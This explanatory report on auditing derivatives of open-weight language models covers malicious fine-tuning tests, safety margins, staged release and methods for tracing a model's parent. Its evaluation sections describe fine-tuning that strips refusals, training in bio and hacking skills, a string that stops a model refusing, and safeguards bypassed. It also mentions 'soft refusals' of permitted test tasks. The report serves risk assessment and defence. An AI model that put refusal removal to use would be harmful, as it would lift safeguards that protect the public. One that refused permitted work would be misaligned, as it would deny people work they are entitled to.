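The original weights can also help an auditor examine a derivative directly. One method of detecting backdoors compares the derivative with the original model, and works less well when the original is unavailable.

Dangerous skills carry over in an even stronger sense. If the original can already build a working exploit, anyone who has it can use it to build one, whatever happens to its derivatives. Because S(x₀) ≤ C(B), a score above the limit shows that the release as a whole exceeds it, but a score below the limit doesn't show that modified versions will stay below it too. An audit of the original can therefore justify holding a model back much more easily than it can justify releasing it.

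A list of the original model's weaknesses is a good place to start testing a derivative, but the auditor also has to look for weaknesses that the modification added. *Accidental Vulnerability* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned on some specialist data, including cybersecurity data, were easier to attack than the original, while their general performance stayed about the same. A downstream developer who checked only general performance would miss the problem.

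### The burden on harmless work

The original audit doesn't cover derivatives, but auditing all of them would be prohibitively expensive. Hugging Face's August report, as quoted by Constellation Research, counts 180 to 210 new derivatives of Qwen models every day. Japan's AI Safety Institute estimated a cost of $679 for its hacking test. At that price, running the test on every new Qwen derivative would cost $45 million to $52 million a year. Smaller models would be cheaper to run, but a real audit includes more than one test and also needs staff.

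Requiring a separate audit for every derivative would be a mistake, because most of the money would go on translation models, customer-service assistants and quantized copies that hardly anyone uses. Williams and colleagues also warn that regulation can fall disproportionately on small developers and discourage useful work.

It doesn't make the original audit any more informative, though. The formula suggests a cheaper alternative to auditing every derivative. If an upstream developer could show that C(B) stays below the limit for a given danger, every derivative made within that budget would also be below it, so one expensive test could replace thousands of small ones for that danger. But testers can only estimate C(B) from below, so they need a generous budget and a margin for methods they haven't tried.

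Some derivatives would still need their own tests. Tse and colleagues recommend lighter measures for models well below the frontier, and new tests after any material change to the training data, the post-training methods, the architecture, the tools or the form of release. For downstream developers, the criterion could be whether a change goes beyond what the upstream developer tried. A clinic that adapts a model to summarise its letters would not normally need an audit. The security firm would need one, because the company never tested how training on several thousand worked exploits would change its model.

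## Testing before release what others could make of a model

Before releasing its model, the company in the invented case could have tested how capable others could make it, rather than waiting for the security firm to show this. It could have trained a copy on worked exploits, given the copy a terminal and run the 40 exercises again. The score would have been an estimate of C(B), the best score anyone could reach from the release on a budget of B.

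The best-documented test of this kind is the one OpenAI ran before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025.

### OpenAI plays the attacker

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI call their method malicious fine-tuning. Other developers had estimated the harm from open-weight releases by reporting how often the unmodified model refused unsafe requests.

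OpenAI assumed an attacker with technical skill, good software for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect training data on dangerous subjects and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing. This attacker couldn't build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch, but could afford a lot of further training. OpenAI simulated the attack using its own best training methods, starting from a nearly finished version of the model.

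The team first used an extra round of reinforcement learning to reduce refusals, rewarding the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to almost zero, and the model kept its scores on general tests. Most makers of "uncensored" models stop there, but the team went on to train it in dangerous skills.

For biology, OpenAI trained gpt-oss to use a web browser while answering questions. The training data included public and internal question sets and the browsing exercises used to train OpenAI's Deep Research tool. Early experiments showed that the model was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. OpenAI therefore had o3, one of its closed models, insert errors into real protocols and trained gpt-oss to find them.

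For hacking, the team used capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver exploits a deliberately flawed system to retrieve a secret text. It trained the model on 264 challenges, some from high-school and college competitions and others uncategorised, and gave it a terminal, standard security tools and a browser. Solutions to many of these challenges are online, so the team blocked every site it could find that hosted solutions. It kept the professional-level challenges for the final test.

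### What the training added

Biology scores rose substantially, partly because the model had stopped refusing. On long-answer questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it always refused. After training, it scored above the expert baseline of about 20%. An auditor who tested only the released version could not have found out how well the model could answer these questions.

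| Biology test | Expert baseline | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|
| Long answers on creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above the experts, below o3, level with other open-weight models |
| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | 80% | One point above o3, level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in protocols (ProtocolQA) | 54% | Below the experts and o3, slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
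| Troubleshooting 52 unpublished protocols | 80th percentile of 12 PhD biologists | Below o3, clearly above other open-weight models |

The comparison with o3 matters because OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", a risk level in its Preparedness Framework. In biology, a model reaches High if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. According to OpenAI, the default gpt-oss-120b did not reach the company's indicative thresholds for High in any category it tracks. OpenAI ran the fine-tuning study to find out whether an attacker could push the model over them.

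SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, ran four more tests with the team. The fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 on average, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing.

Training barely changed the hacking scores. The score on professional challenges rose by less than the margin of error, and the model still scored below o3. The team also tested models on five cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an attacker has to work through in several steps. Every model scored zero on them unless it received hints.

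Wallace and colleagues explain the difference convincingly. The original model never refused the hacking tasks, so removing refusals gained nothing. Browsing didn't help much either. The fine-tuned model didn't try to browse 74% of the time, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as misjudging time limits, making errors in tool commands and abandoning promising approaches. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively on that kind of work, and training it on 264 more puzzles didn't fix these weaknesses.

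The team also tried having the model imitate a stronger model's successful solutions, and using a scaffold that proposed several next actions and had the model pick one. None of these methods added more than four points.

Data filtering seemed ineffective on gpt-oss. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets by about half before pre-training. It had not done this for o4-mini, a closed model with similar general ability, yet the two models had similar biology scores after both had anti-refusal training. However, halving the data is a much weaker measure than removing a subject, as O'Brien and colleagues tried to do, so the result provides little evidence about thorough filtering.

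### Success in k tries

Attackers can often try again. Testers therefore report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds, averaged over the exercises. To estimate it for one exercise, a tester runs the model n times, counts c successes and calculates

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tries out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures. If a model solves an exercise in 3 of 20 tries, its pass@1 is 15% and its pass@5 is 60%.

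Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives good reasons for using this measure in hacking tests. The challenges end in plain success or failure, many have several solutions, and real attackers get more than one chance. Meta allowed ten 15-minute tries per challenge. Of the 40 challenges in Cybench, a public collection, gpt-oss-120b solved 11 and Meta's own model solved 10.

OpenAI's team asked how many tries its model would need to reach 75% on the professional challenges. It fitted this curve to the measured scores:

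pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^(k^α)

Here p is the chance of success in one try, and α accounts for the tendency of repeated tries to fail in the same way. If α is 1, the tries are independent. The fit gave 367 tries. If p were 20%, independent tries would reach a 75% chance of at least one success after seven. If the model needs 367 tries to reach that chance, α is about 0.31, and the 367 tries are equivalent to only about six independent ones.

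The team calls this estimate naive. The curve assumes that the model will eventually solve every challenge, but if some are beyond its ability, as they may be, 367 is too low. With a better scaffold, the model could need fewer tries. The paper also gives two different targets, 75% in the text and 50% in a chart caption. The safer conclusion is that the model would need hundreds of tries.

Whether needing hundreds of tries would stop an attacker depends on where the tries take place. Someone searching open-source code for flaws on a private machine can fail 366 times unnoticed, but someone attacking a live network probably can't. An auditor should therefore choose k, the number of tries allowed, separately for each danger and state it beside the score.

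### How far the result can be trusted

OpenAI fine-tuned its own model but not the three open-weight models it compared it with: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. This made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it probably was, which is the safer way to err when deciding whether to release a model. The team's comparison using the released model, without browsing, is fairer. On most biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the same level.

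Other choices could have led the team to underestimate the worst case. The scaffolds were simple loops with a browser or terminal, and more elaborate ones can raise scores by many points. The training sets were small and left out important skills, including exploiting previously unknown flaws in real software. The team also acknowledged that an attacker might gain more by further pre-training the model on the biology texts that had been filtered out.

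METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method before the release and made 17 recommendations. OpenAI counted nine as adopted, while METR's table shows eight. The review improved the study. For example, METR asked for extra checks on ProtocolQA, and OpenAI reran every model on a corrected version of the test because an earlier version had overstated performance.

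OpenAI accepted only suggestions that it could carry out within 14 working days, and METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI's approval before the review was published. METR's main remaining concern was that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for "High". OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not share them. Readers can see that the model scored below o3, but not how close either model came to those thresholds.

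Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* criticises the release decision for being made by internal standards "without external oversight". The criticism is fair if "oversight" means power over the decision, but outsiders did examine the work.

The study also left out attackers who build on retraining that someone else has already done, which matters for long chains of derivatives. METR notes that the threat model did not include, for instance, a biology start-up that does major retraining for its own purposes and then releases the weights for others to build on.

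The study's main limitation now is that its models date from 2025, when none could get through a cyber range without hints. In 2026, GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 simulated attacks. The finding that specialised training adds little to hacking ability may also be out of date, because gpt-oss was held back by weak general skills, such as managing its time and tools. A model that already has those skills has more to gain from specialised training. Z.ai's large gains on exploit tests fit this explanation, although Z.ai may have improved general skills in the same round. The method is still useful, but the test has to be repeated for each new model.

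### Marginal and absolute risk

Marginal risk is the harm a release adds to what people could already do with existing models and tools. Absolute risk is the total harm they could do with the new model. If ten similar models are already online, a new model that can help a novice make a pathogen may have a marginal risk close to zero, but its absolute risk is still high.

Developers have good reason to consider marginal risk, because withholding a model that adds no danger beyond that of models already available to the public denies people its benefits and protects nobody. OpenAI's team gave marginal risk more consideration than in earlier releases because a developer can do so little after publishing a model's weights.

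The drawback is that each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 20 on a test of dangerous skills and 50 is the level society can't safely accept. If each new release adds 4 points, every developer can truthfully say that its model made little difference, but the eighth release scores 52. Wallace and colleagues advise developers to consider absolute risk too, in case a series of releases gradually pushes open-weight models to high or critical levels "even without any clear step change improvements".

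Baselines have already moved in this way. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with the open-weight models of mid-2025. By May 2026, gpt-oss was itself one of the three models that Meta used as a comparison for its Code World Model, a 32-billion-weight model for programming. Meta concluded that its model added no frontier risk. This looks reasonable, because the model scored at or below the comparison models on most of the tests and so didn't raise the baseline. The danger comes from models that score slightly above the baseline, because each release can raise it. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers regularly review whether the cumulative trend has changed the level at which release is acceptable.

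Benchmark scores are also an indirect measure of marginal risk. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes a more direct one, the human uplift trial, in which one group attempts a task with access to a model and a control group attempts it without. If the control group can use models that are already available, the difference between the groups' results is close to the marginal effect. These trials need human volunteers and safe stand-ins for dangerous tasks, so a developer can't easily repeat them for every version of a model.

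### Choosing which modifications to try

OpenAI's study is a tampering evaluation, in which testers change a model's weights or internal workings and then measure what it can do. Testers usually fine-tune the model, but they can also prune its weights, edit them directly, merge the model with another, quantize it, or steer it by altering its internal activity while it runs. They can also distill it by training a second model on its output. Casper and colleagues report that research has concentrated on fine-tuning, although several of the other changes can also impair safety.

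Tampering with a model can also help predict how well attacks that don't change the weights will work. Che and colleagues compared six kinds of tampering with five kinds of prompt attack, and found that the success of tampering gave a conservative estimate of how well new prompt attacks would work. The developer of a closed model could therefore use tampering tests to look for skills that the developer's own prompts have failed to reveal.

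The budget should match that of the most capable group likely to share its work. It should be stated in money and staff time as well as training steps. Casper and colleagues point out that results are hard to compare because researchers measure attacks in different units, such as tokens, steps, computing power and effort.

Results depend heavily on the training settings. The learning rate controls the size of each update to the weights. If it is too low, the model hardly changes, and if it is too high, training damages the model's general ability and may remove the dangerous skill too. In both cases, testers can mistake failed training for a robust safeguard. The training data, the length of the run and the algorithm also matter.

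Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. Four learning rates, three run lengths, five datasets and six kinds of modification make 360 runs. At the earlier estimate of $26 for one long run on a small model, these would cost about $9,400 in total. Each run on a frontier model would cost far more. According to Casper and colleagues, nobody yet has a general understanding of which combinations are necessary and which redundant.

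The tester should report the best result from all the runs, since an attacker would keep only the best version. But the highest of 360 scores will be partly luck, especially on a test with only 40 exercises, so the tester should test that version again on new exercises, much as OpenAI kept its professional challenges out of training.

Two groups have released software to make this work more consistent. Dombrowski and colleagues' *Safety Gap Toolkit* measures how much more dangerous a model becomes when testers remove its safeguards, and Hossain and colleagues' framework runs a set of tampering attacks. Casper and colleagues consider both incomplete because neither fully accounts for how much results depend on the settings or for the variety of possible attacks. A developer could still use them to set a minimum standard, provided it didn't design its safeguards to withstand those particular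 attacks.

### Who else has tested this way

Few developers have reported such tests. Casper and colleagues checked the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025, one from each of ten organisations, and found a tampering evaluation only for gpt-oss. They found no such evaluation for the image and video generators they examined, although modified image models have the best-documented record of harm. Developers may have run tests without reporting them.

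At least one other company, the American AI developer Thinking Machines, reported a test in 2026. It released the weights of its model Inkling on 15 July. Its *A Safe Path to Open Weights* explains that the company fine-tuned versions of Inkling and the smaller Inkling-Small to comply with harmful requests, then ran them on its tests of hacking and of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. The altered versions gave no new help with these tasks and remained comparable to existing open-weight models.

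This is weaker evidence than OpenAI's. The company describes training the model not to refuse, but not training it in dangerous skills, so the test seems to cover only OpenAI's first step. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) gives no scores for the "refusal-suppressed variants", so outsiders can't check how close these variants came to other models. The company did give four outside organisations early access, including FAR.AI, which tested for these same dangers. None found a meaningful increase in risk over existing open-weight models.

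Meta left malicious fine-tuning out of its tests of Code World Model, assuming that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. That assumption is hard to defend, because a non-expert can download a version that an expert has already modified. Meta acknowledges that fine-tuning would make the assessment more complete and plans to include it in future.

Meta's own results show why the omission matters. On Cybench, gpt-oss-120b sometimes gave general advice about a challenge instead of attempting it. Meta suggests that these "soft refusals" may partly explain why the model solved none of the hard challenges. If so, the baseline was too low, and some of the measured differences between models were differences in willingness to attempt the challenges.

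### Leaving a safety margin

Even a thorough test can't cover methods that nobody has invented yet. A developer can allow for them by setting its limit for release below the level it considers dangerous. If L is the dangerous level, S is the best score from the tampering tests and m is the margin, the developer releases the weights only if

S + m ≤ L

Suppose the invented company considers a model dangerous if it can solve 20 of the 40 exercises, and its own modified versions solve at most 15. If the company adds a margin of 3 to that score, it would release the model, but with a margin of 6 it would not. Because the margin can change the decision, the developer should set it before seeing the results.

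In their framework for open-weight models, Tse and colleagues give two main reasons for a margin. After release, the model can be used in settings that the developer never considered, and every type of attacker gets access at once. They also consider how well society can withstand the harm. The same model could therefore be acceptable in a country with strong cyber defences and too risky in one without them, but a developer that publishes weights can't choose which countries get the model.

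The framework sorts models into three zones. Green means a model is ready for full release, which requires the remaining risk to be broadly acceptable for the original model and for "uncensored" and maliciously fine-tuned versions. Yellow means restricted or gradual release, and red means suspension. Tse and colleagues recommend judging the risk as a whole instead of testing each factor separately. This is flexible, but it leaves each developer to decide how large the margin should be.

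Z.ai's models suggest that a small margin would soon be exceeded. GLM-5.3 came two months after GLM-5.2 and scored 30 points higher on ExploitBench with the same pre-trained base. A margin of 10 points on GLM-5.2 would have covered only a third of that gain. Most outsiders could not match Z.ai's training effort, so 30 points is probably too large for a general margin. But it is a measured gain from post-training, and a developer that chose a much smaller margin should explain why.

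OpenAI's comparison with o3 served as an informal margin, because the fine-tuned model generally scored below o3, which was below the limit. Without published thresholds, nobody outside the company can tell how wide that margin was.

### Releasing in stages

Developers can also widen access gradually while they still control the weights, and stop if they find a problem. Thinking Machines describes a possible sequence in which selected defenders first use the model through an API to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. Vetted groups then fine-tune it on the developer's servers, and safety researchers examine its internal workings. The public gets monitored access before anyone can download the weights.

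The fine-tuning stage is the most relevant to derivatives because it shows what outsiders can make of the model while the developer can still withdraw it. Casper and colleagues note that a developer using this stage to see realistic misuse would typically not want to restrict the training data.

They also discuss more technical ways to give partial access. A developer could keep some layers of the model on its own servers and let users run the rest, but this slows the model down, and attackers may be able to reconstruct the missing layers. Encryption that lets users run a model without seeing its weights is practical only for models with tens of millions of weights, thousands of times fewer than a frontier model has.

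In a recent example of staged release, Z.ai delayed the GLM-5.3 weights for two weeks from 14 August 2026. Security partners had access first, and broader API access followed. Axios reports that Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects' code for flaws. The weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August, according to *GLM-5.3* on the German site KIberblick.

ChinaTechNews' *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) quotes a researcher at Concordia AI who believed Z.ai was the first Chinese developer to publicly cite safety as the reason for delaying open weights. Concordia is not a neutral judge, since it later wrote its framework with Z.ai, but the delay did depart from publishing everything at once.

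The benefits are harder to establish. The two-week delay gave defenders a head start, but outsiders don't know how many flaws they repaired in that time. The work on the safeguards had little lasting effect, since Fasano and colleagues bypassed them with simple techniques in September. Z.ai also announced the length of the delay at the start and published the weights exactly two weeks later, which suggests that the planned date influenced the decision at least as much as the test results did.

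Tse and colleagues present the release as an example of good practice and write that Z.ai published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Their account doesn't mention malicious fine-tuning, although in the same framework they call testing under adversarial fine-tuning necessary before any open-weight release. Such a test would have been the best use of the two weeks, because they were Z.ai's last chance to act on the result.

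## Tracing a modified model back to its origin

Findings about a base model often apply to its derivatives, but nobody can warn the users of those derivatives without knowing which models they are. Suppose the invented company discovers, a month after release, that a certain string of characters makes its model stop refusing requests. Fine-tuning tends to preserve such weaknesses, so the company wants to warn the users of every derivative. It can find the security firm's version if the firm named the original on its download page, but it may never find the testing business's agent, which customers reach through an API under another brand name.

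Large organisations have the same problem with their own software. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a case where an audit finds a fault in a base model, and the organisation has to work out which of its other models came from it before it can withdraw, retrain or strengthen them. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) adds that a model inherits its ancestors' training data along with their weights, so a family tree also shows which models inherited a biased or unlicensed dataset.

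### What developers declare

The easiest place to look is the model's page. On Hugging Face, an uploader can name a parent model in the "base model" field and describe the model on its card. Horwitz and colleagues found that fewer than 30% of models named a parent. They also state that over 60% have no documentation, but *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, 2024) gives that figure as the share with no information about their heritage. The narrower claim is more plausible, because Laufer and colleagues found that most models have a card.

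If a model card's parent field is empty, its text may still name the parent. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) tests this on 2,055 links between derivatives and their known parents, after removing the field. A simple program that extracted model names from the cards found the right parent 54.3% of the time. When it did, the parent was nearly always the first model named on the card. All of these derivatives had a recorded parent, though, so their cards are probably better than average.

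Training data is harder to trace. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) started with 152,246 models, including those with at least one like and their declared ancestors. They could link only 39,942 (about 26%) to a dataset, even counting datasets that only an ancestor had declared. Of the 12,514 dataset names they collected, 2,321 didn't lead to an identifiable dataset.

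Declarations can also be wrong, because an uploader makes a mistake or a third party re-uploads someone else's model without the details. Bin Adil and Aamir cite a worse case, Llama3-V, a 2024 project that turned out to be largely a copy of another model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. The licence is a poor clue to a model's origin, because Laufer and colleagues found that licences tend to become more permissive down a family tree, sometimes contrary to the original's terms.

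A software bill of materials lists every package in a program with its origin and licence. Two common formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have extensions for AI models and datasets, but these formats can't fill in information that nobody recorded. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) argues that auditors can't use these standards until there is a reliable way to recover the missing data.

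Even good records get lost when datasets and models are reused. Jewitt and colleagues studied permissively licensed datasets and models that came with full licence texts and copyright notices, which later users are supposed to keep. Only 27.6% of the models trained on such datasets kept the dataset's notice, and 5.8% of the applications built on such models kept the model's. In *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026), a survey of people who publish and use models, 36% of publishers and 22% of users named missing links from models to their parent models as a barrier to tracing.

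A developer can also sign a file digitally. The signature proves that the holder of a particular key approved exactly that file, so a customer can detect an altered copy. It doesn't show which model the developer started from.

### Comparing weights

If an auditor doubts the declaration and has both models' weights, the best check is to compare them. Two models trained separately start from different random weights and end up with largely unrelated ones, even if they share a design. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little, so a derivative stays close to its parent.

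Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen used this to recover whole family trees. For two models u and v with L layers, they calculate

d(u, v) = (1/L) × the sum over all layers of ‖u_l − v_l‖

where ‖u_l − v_l‖ is the straight-line distance between the two models' weights in layer l. In a tree of 21 models, this distance rose almost exactly in step with the number of links between two models (a correlation of 0.99). For LoRA they count independent changes instead. With r set to 16, an adapted model differs from its parent in at most 16 independent ways per block, and from another adapted model with the same parent in up to 32.

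Distance is the same in both directions, so it can't separate parent from child. For that, the team uses kurtosis, a measure of how much a set of numbers is dominated by extreme values:

kurtosis = E[(w − μ)⁴] / (E[(w − μ)²])²

Here w is a weight, μ is the average weight and E means the average over the layer. If half the weights are 1 and half are −1, the kurtosis is 1. If 98% are 0 and the rest are split evenly between 1 and −1, it is 50. The team found that kurtosis rises during pre-training and falls during fine-tuning, so the fine-tuned model in a pair should have the lower kurtosis. An algorithm then finds the tree with the smallest total distance, adding a penalty for links that seem to point the wrong way.

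The method got 94% of links right, including their direction, in a set of 105 fully fine-tuned image models. It got 96% right in a similar set made with LoRA adapters of equal size. It was less accurate when a family mixed the two kinds of training. Removing 90% of the weights lowered accuracy by only 4%. On five published versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, it got three of the four links right.

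These are mostly small image models, and the user has to tell the program whether each model came from general or specialised training. The method also doesn't scale easily. Checking every pair of the 3.2 million models on Hugging Face would take about 5 trillion comparisons, although differences in shape would rule out many of them immediately.

Bin Adil and Aamir avoid most of that work with modelDNA, a tool that compares a suspect with 37 well-known base models. It takes about two minutes and reads 100 to 300 MB of a model that may take up 15 GB. One of its four measures, the similarity of sampled weights, was 0.998 between a Mistral model and its quantized copy, against 0.003 for an unrelated model of the same shape. Someone can disguise a copied model by reordering its neurons, which rearranges the weights without changing what the model computes. Another measure guards against this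 by using the singular values of a weight matrix, which describe how strongly it stretches its inputs in different directions and don't change when its rows and columns are reordered.

The tool can also estimate the proportions in which parent models were merged. If a merged model has weights y = αx₁ + (1 − α)x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the parents' weights, the same equation holds for any sample of them. If a particular weight is 0.20 in one parent, 0.40 in the other and 0.26 in the merge, α is 0.7. The tool fits about half a million such equations for each type of layer. In one merge with published proportions, its estimates were within 0.011 of the true values. Casper and colleagues list mixed parentage as an unsolved problem, so this is useful progress, although the evidence comes from a few merges.

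In modelDNA's main test, all 13 derivatives matched the right parent and none of the 107 unrelated pairs matched. With so few pairs, the actual false-match rate could still be almost 3%.

A similarity score means little without scores for unrelated models to compare it with. In July 2025, an anonymous group published evidence that Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE came from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. One pattern in the weights had a correlation of 0.927 between the two models. Huawei denied the claim, and people argued about the number for days until someone showed that unrelated pairs usually score between 0.3 and 0.7. Bin Adil and Aamir therefore report the range for unrelated models beside every score.

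### Testing a model through its answers

An auditor can see only the answers of a model behind an API. Nikolić and colleagues send the suspect model and the candidate parent the same short random prompts and calculate how often their next tokens match. They repeat this with control models that are certainly not ancestors. They count the candidate as the parent only if the suspect matches it significantly more often than it matches every control.

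Suppose the testing business's agent gives the same next token as the company's model on 480 of 1,000 prompts, and the same as the closest control on 400. The test divides the difference by its standard error:

z = (0.48 − 0.40) / √(2 × 0.44 × 0.56 / 1,000) ≈ 3.6

where 0.44 is the average of the two rates. If the true rates were equal, a difference this large in the candidate's favour would occur about twice in 10,000 tests.

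The team tested the method on more than 600 models with up to 4 billion weights. With 3,000 prompts, 90% to 95% of the matches it reported were correct, and it found 80% to 90% of the true matches. More prompts did not always help, because the test began to pick up slight similarities between unrelated models. The choice of controls mattered even more. With only four random controls, fewer than 10% of the reported matches were correct on the more varied of two test sets. An auditor testing a coding model needs other coding models as controls, or the ordinary similarity between coding models will be mistaken for descent.

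A different prompt format can also spoil the comparison, because it changes the wording of the answers. Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, therefore use multiple-choice questions. They select 40 questions to which the source model confidently gives the same wrong answer, whatever the order of the options, and an unrelated model seldom does. The name comes from the study of manuscripts, where scholars use inherited variants to work out which texts descend from which.

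At a threshold that wrongly matched 1% of unrelated pairs, Stemma found 87.8% of related pairs, while the next-token test found 19.4%. Much of the gap came from mismatched formats. When every model received plain prompts, Stemma found 89.8% and the best competing method found 81.6%. Stemma also remained effective when the suspect model had a new system prompt or a search tool, as the testing business's agent would have.

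Neither team tested its method against a developer trying to hide a model's origin. Stemma's questions come mainly from one public collection, so a developer could train a model to answer them differently. Zhang and colleagues warn against basing an accusation or penalty on a score alone.

### One suspect and a thousand candidate parents

A false-match rate of 1% applies to each comparison. If an auditor compares an unlabelled model with 1,000 candidate parents, one of which is the real one, the other 999 will produce about 10 false matches on average (999 × 0.01). If the test finds the real parent 88% of the time, the list of matches will average about 11 names, about 10 of them wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance of no false matches is 0.99⁹⁹⁹, or about 1 in 23,000.

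The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable risk of error by the number of comparisons. A candidate's p-value is the probability that an unrelated model would produce a result at least as strong. To keep the chance of any false match below 5% across 1,000 comparisons, the auditor accepts a candidate only if its p-value is at most 0.05/1,000, or 0.00005. This reduces the expected number of false matches from 10 to 0.05.

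Nikolić and colleagues use a slightly less strict version, the Holm–Bonferroni method. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with 0.05/1,000, the second with 0.05/999 and so on, and stops at the first failure. If the three smallest p-values are 0.00001, 0.002 and 0.004, only the first candidate passes, whereas all three would pass a plain 1% threshold.

A stricter threshold misses more real parents, and setting it requires a more precise estimate of the test's error rate. Stemma's 1% rate comes from 672 unrelated pairs, so it rests on about six errors. That sample is too small to set a threshold for one error in 20,000, which the correction requires here.

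When there are many candidates, Nikolić and colleagues pick the one most similar to the suspect model and test whether it stands out from the rest. This avoids having to judge each candidate separately, but it can identify only one parent. If the pool also contains a grandparent that is nearly as similar, the test may show that neither stands out.

Qiu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models*, return a set of likely ancestors instead. Their program measures each candidate's distance from the suspect on many prompts. For candidate i it calculates

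t_i = (distance of i − average distance of the pool) / standard error

and takes the lowest value, which belongs to the candidate that stands out most. To see whether that value could be luck, the program shuffles the distances among the candidates for each prompt, finds the new lowest value, and repeats this 1,000 times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that produce a value as low as the real one. If it is 5% or less, the candidate joins the set, and the program starts again with the rest. It stops when no remaining candidate stands out.

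With 1,000 candidates, the program would make one decision about the whole pool in each round, whereas a pairwise test would make 1,000 separate decisions. If only a parent and a grandparent stood out, the program would add those two to its set of likely ancestors and stop. In an experiment with 50 candidates, two of them true ancestors, the set included both 96% of the time and had 2.1 members on average. The largest pool tested had 100 candidates, so the method's performance with 1,000 is still unknown.

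With the 5% setting and enough prompts, the set should include every true ancestor at least 95% of the time. This doesn't mean that 95% of the models in the set are true ancestors. Keeping unrelated models out depends on the ancestors being clearly more similar to the modified model than the other candidates are. The team normally used 100,000 prompts, which could be expensive on a commercial API.

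How strict a tracing test should be depends on how the auditor will use the result. Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation the worst error a tracing tool can make, so theirs gives no verdict in doubtful cases. That is sensible for a dispute over copying, but for a safety warning, missing a derivative is usually worse than a false match. A business that gets an unnecessary warning loses an hour checking its model, while a business that gets no warning keeps running a vulnerable model. If the invented company compared its model with 1,000 suspects and got 10 false matches, it could reasonably warn all 10.

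### Which model came first

Agreement between two models' answers is symmetrical, so it can't show which is the parent. Auditors need to know this before warning about a weakness, because one that training added to a derivative doesn't affect the original. In November 2026, Ogawa and colleagues published a way to infer which model is the parent without the weights. The method requires the probability that the model gives to each token of a submitted text, which many chat services don't provide. It also requires examples of every task that developers may have trained the models on and, in the main version, knowledge of which model is the root of the family tree.

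Fine-tuning on a task makes that task's examples more probable, and later derivatives tend to inherit the increase. For models f and m, let δ be the average log-probability per token that m gives to a task's examples, minus the average that f gives. If f is the parent of m, δ should be large for one task and close to zero for the others. The score for each possible link is

s(f → m) = δ₁ − max(δ₂, |δ_min|)

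where δ₁ is the largest δ, δ₂ the second largest and δ_min the lowest.

Suppose one developer trains a base model on medical questions, which adds 0.4 on medical examples, and another then trains this medical model on translation, which adds 0.3 on translation examples. The link from the medical model to the final model scores 0.3 − 0 = 0.3. The link from the base model to the final model scores 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1, because two tasks have changed. The reversed link, from the final model to the medical model, scores −0.3. The method therefore picks the medical model as the parent of the final model.

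In 25 small trees built from Llama and Qwen models, the method identified the right parent 74% of the time when the team used the actual training examples. With other examples of the same tasks, it was right 56% of the time, compared with 51% for a method that used only similarity and the known root. An outside auditor rarely has the training examples, so 56% is the more realistic figure. That is much better than guessing, which would be right at most 17% of the time, but too low to settle a dispute. Comparing the models' weights revealed every link in the same trees, but not which model in each link was the parent, so an auditor who can get the weights should start by comparing them.

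| Method | What the auditor needs | Changes it has handled | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family trees (Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen) | Weights of all the models | Fine-tuning, LoRA, pruning, quantization | One parent per model; tested mainly on image models |
| modelDNA (Bin Adil and Aamir) | A sample of the suspect's weights | Fine-tuning, quantization, some merges | Added or removed layers; distillation |
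| Next-token test (Nikolić and colleagues) | Answers from the suspect, candidates and controls | Ordinary fine-tuning | Different prompt formats; poor controls |
| Stemma (Zhang and colleagues) | The source's token probabilities and the suspect's answers | Fine-tuning, adapters, merging, quantization, new system prompts | The suspect has to handle multiple-choice questions |
| Provenance set (Qiu and colleagues) | Answers to tens of thousands of prompts | Up to two generations of derivation | Tested on models of up to 3 billion weights |
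| Direction of descent (Ogawa and colleagues) | Token probabilities for supplied texts, and a list of tasks | LoRA and full fine-tuning | Merges; missing generations |

### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student can pick up the teacher's skills without its weights, so comparing weights can't reveal the teacher. For example, an auditor who compared the weights of DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models could trace them to Alibaba's Qwen, but would miss the DeepSeek model whose outputs supplied much of the new training.

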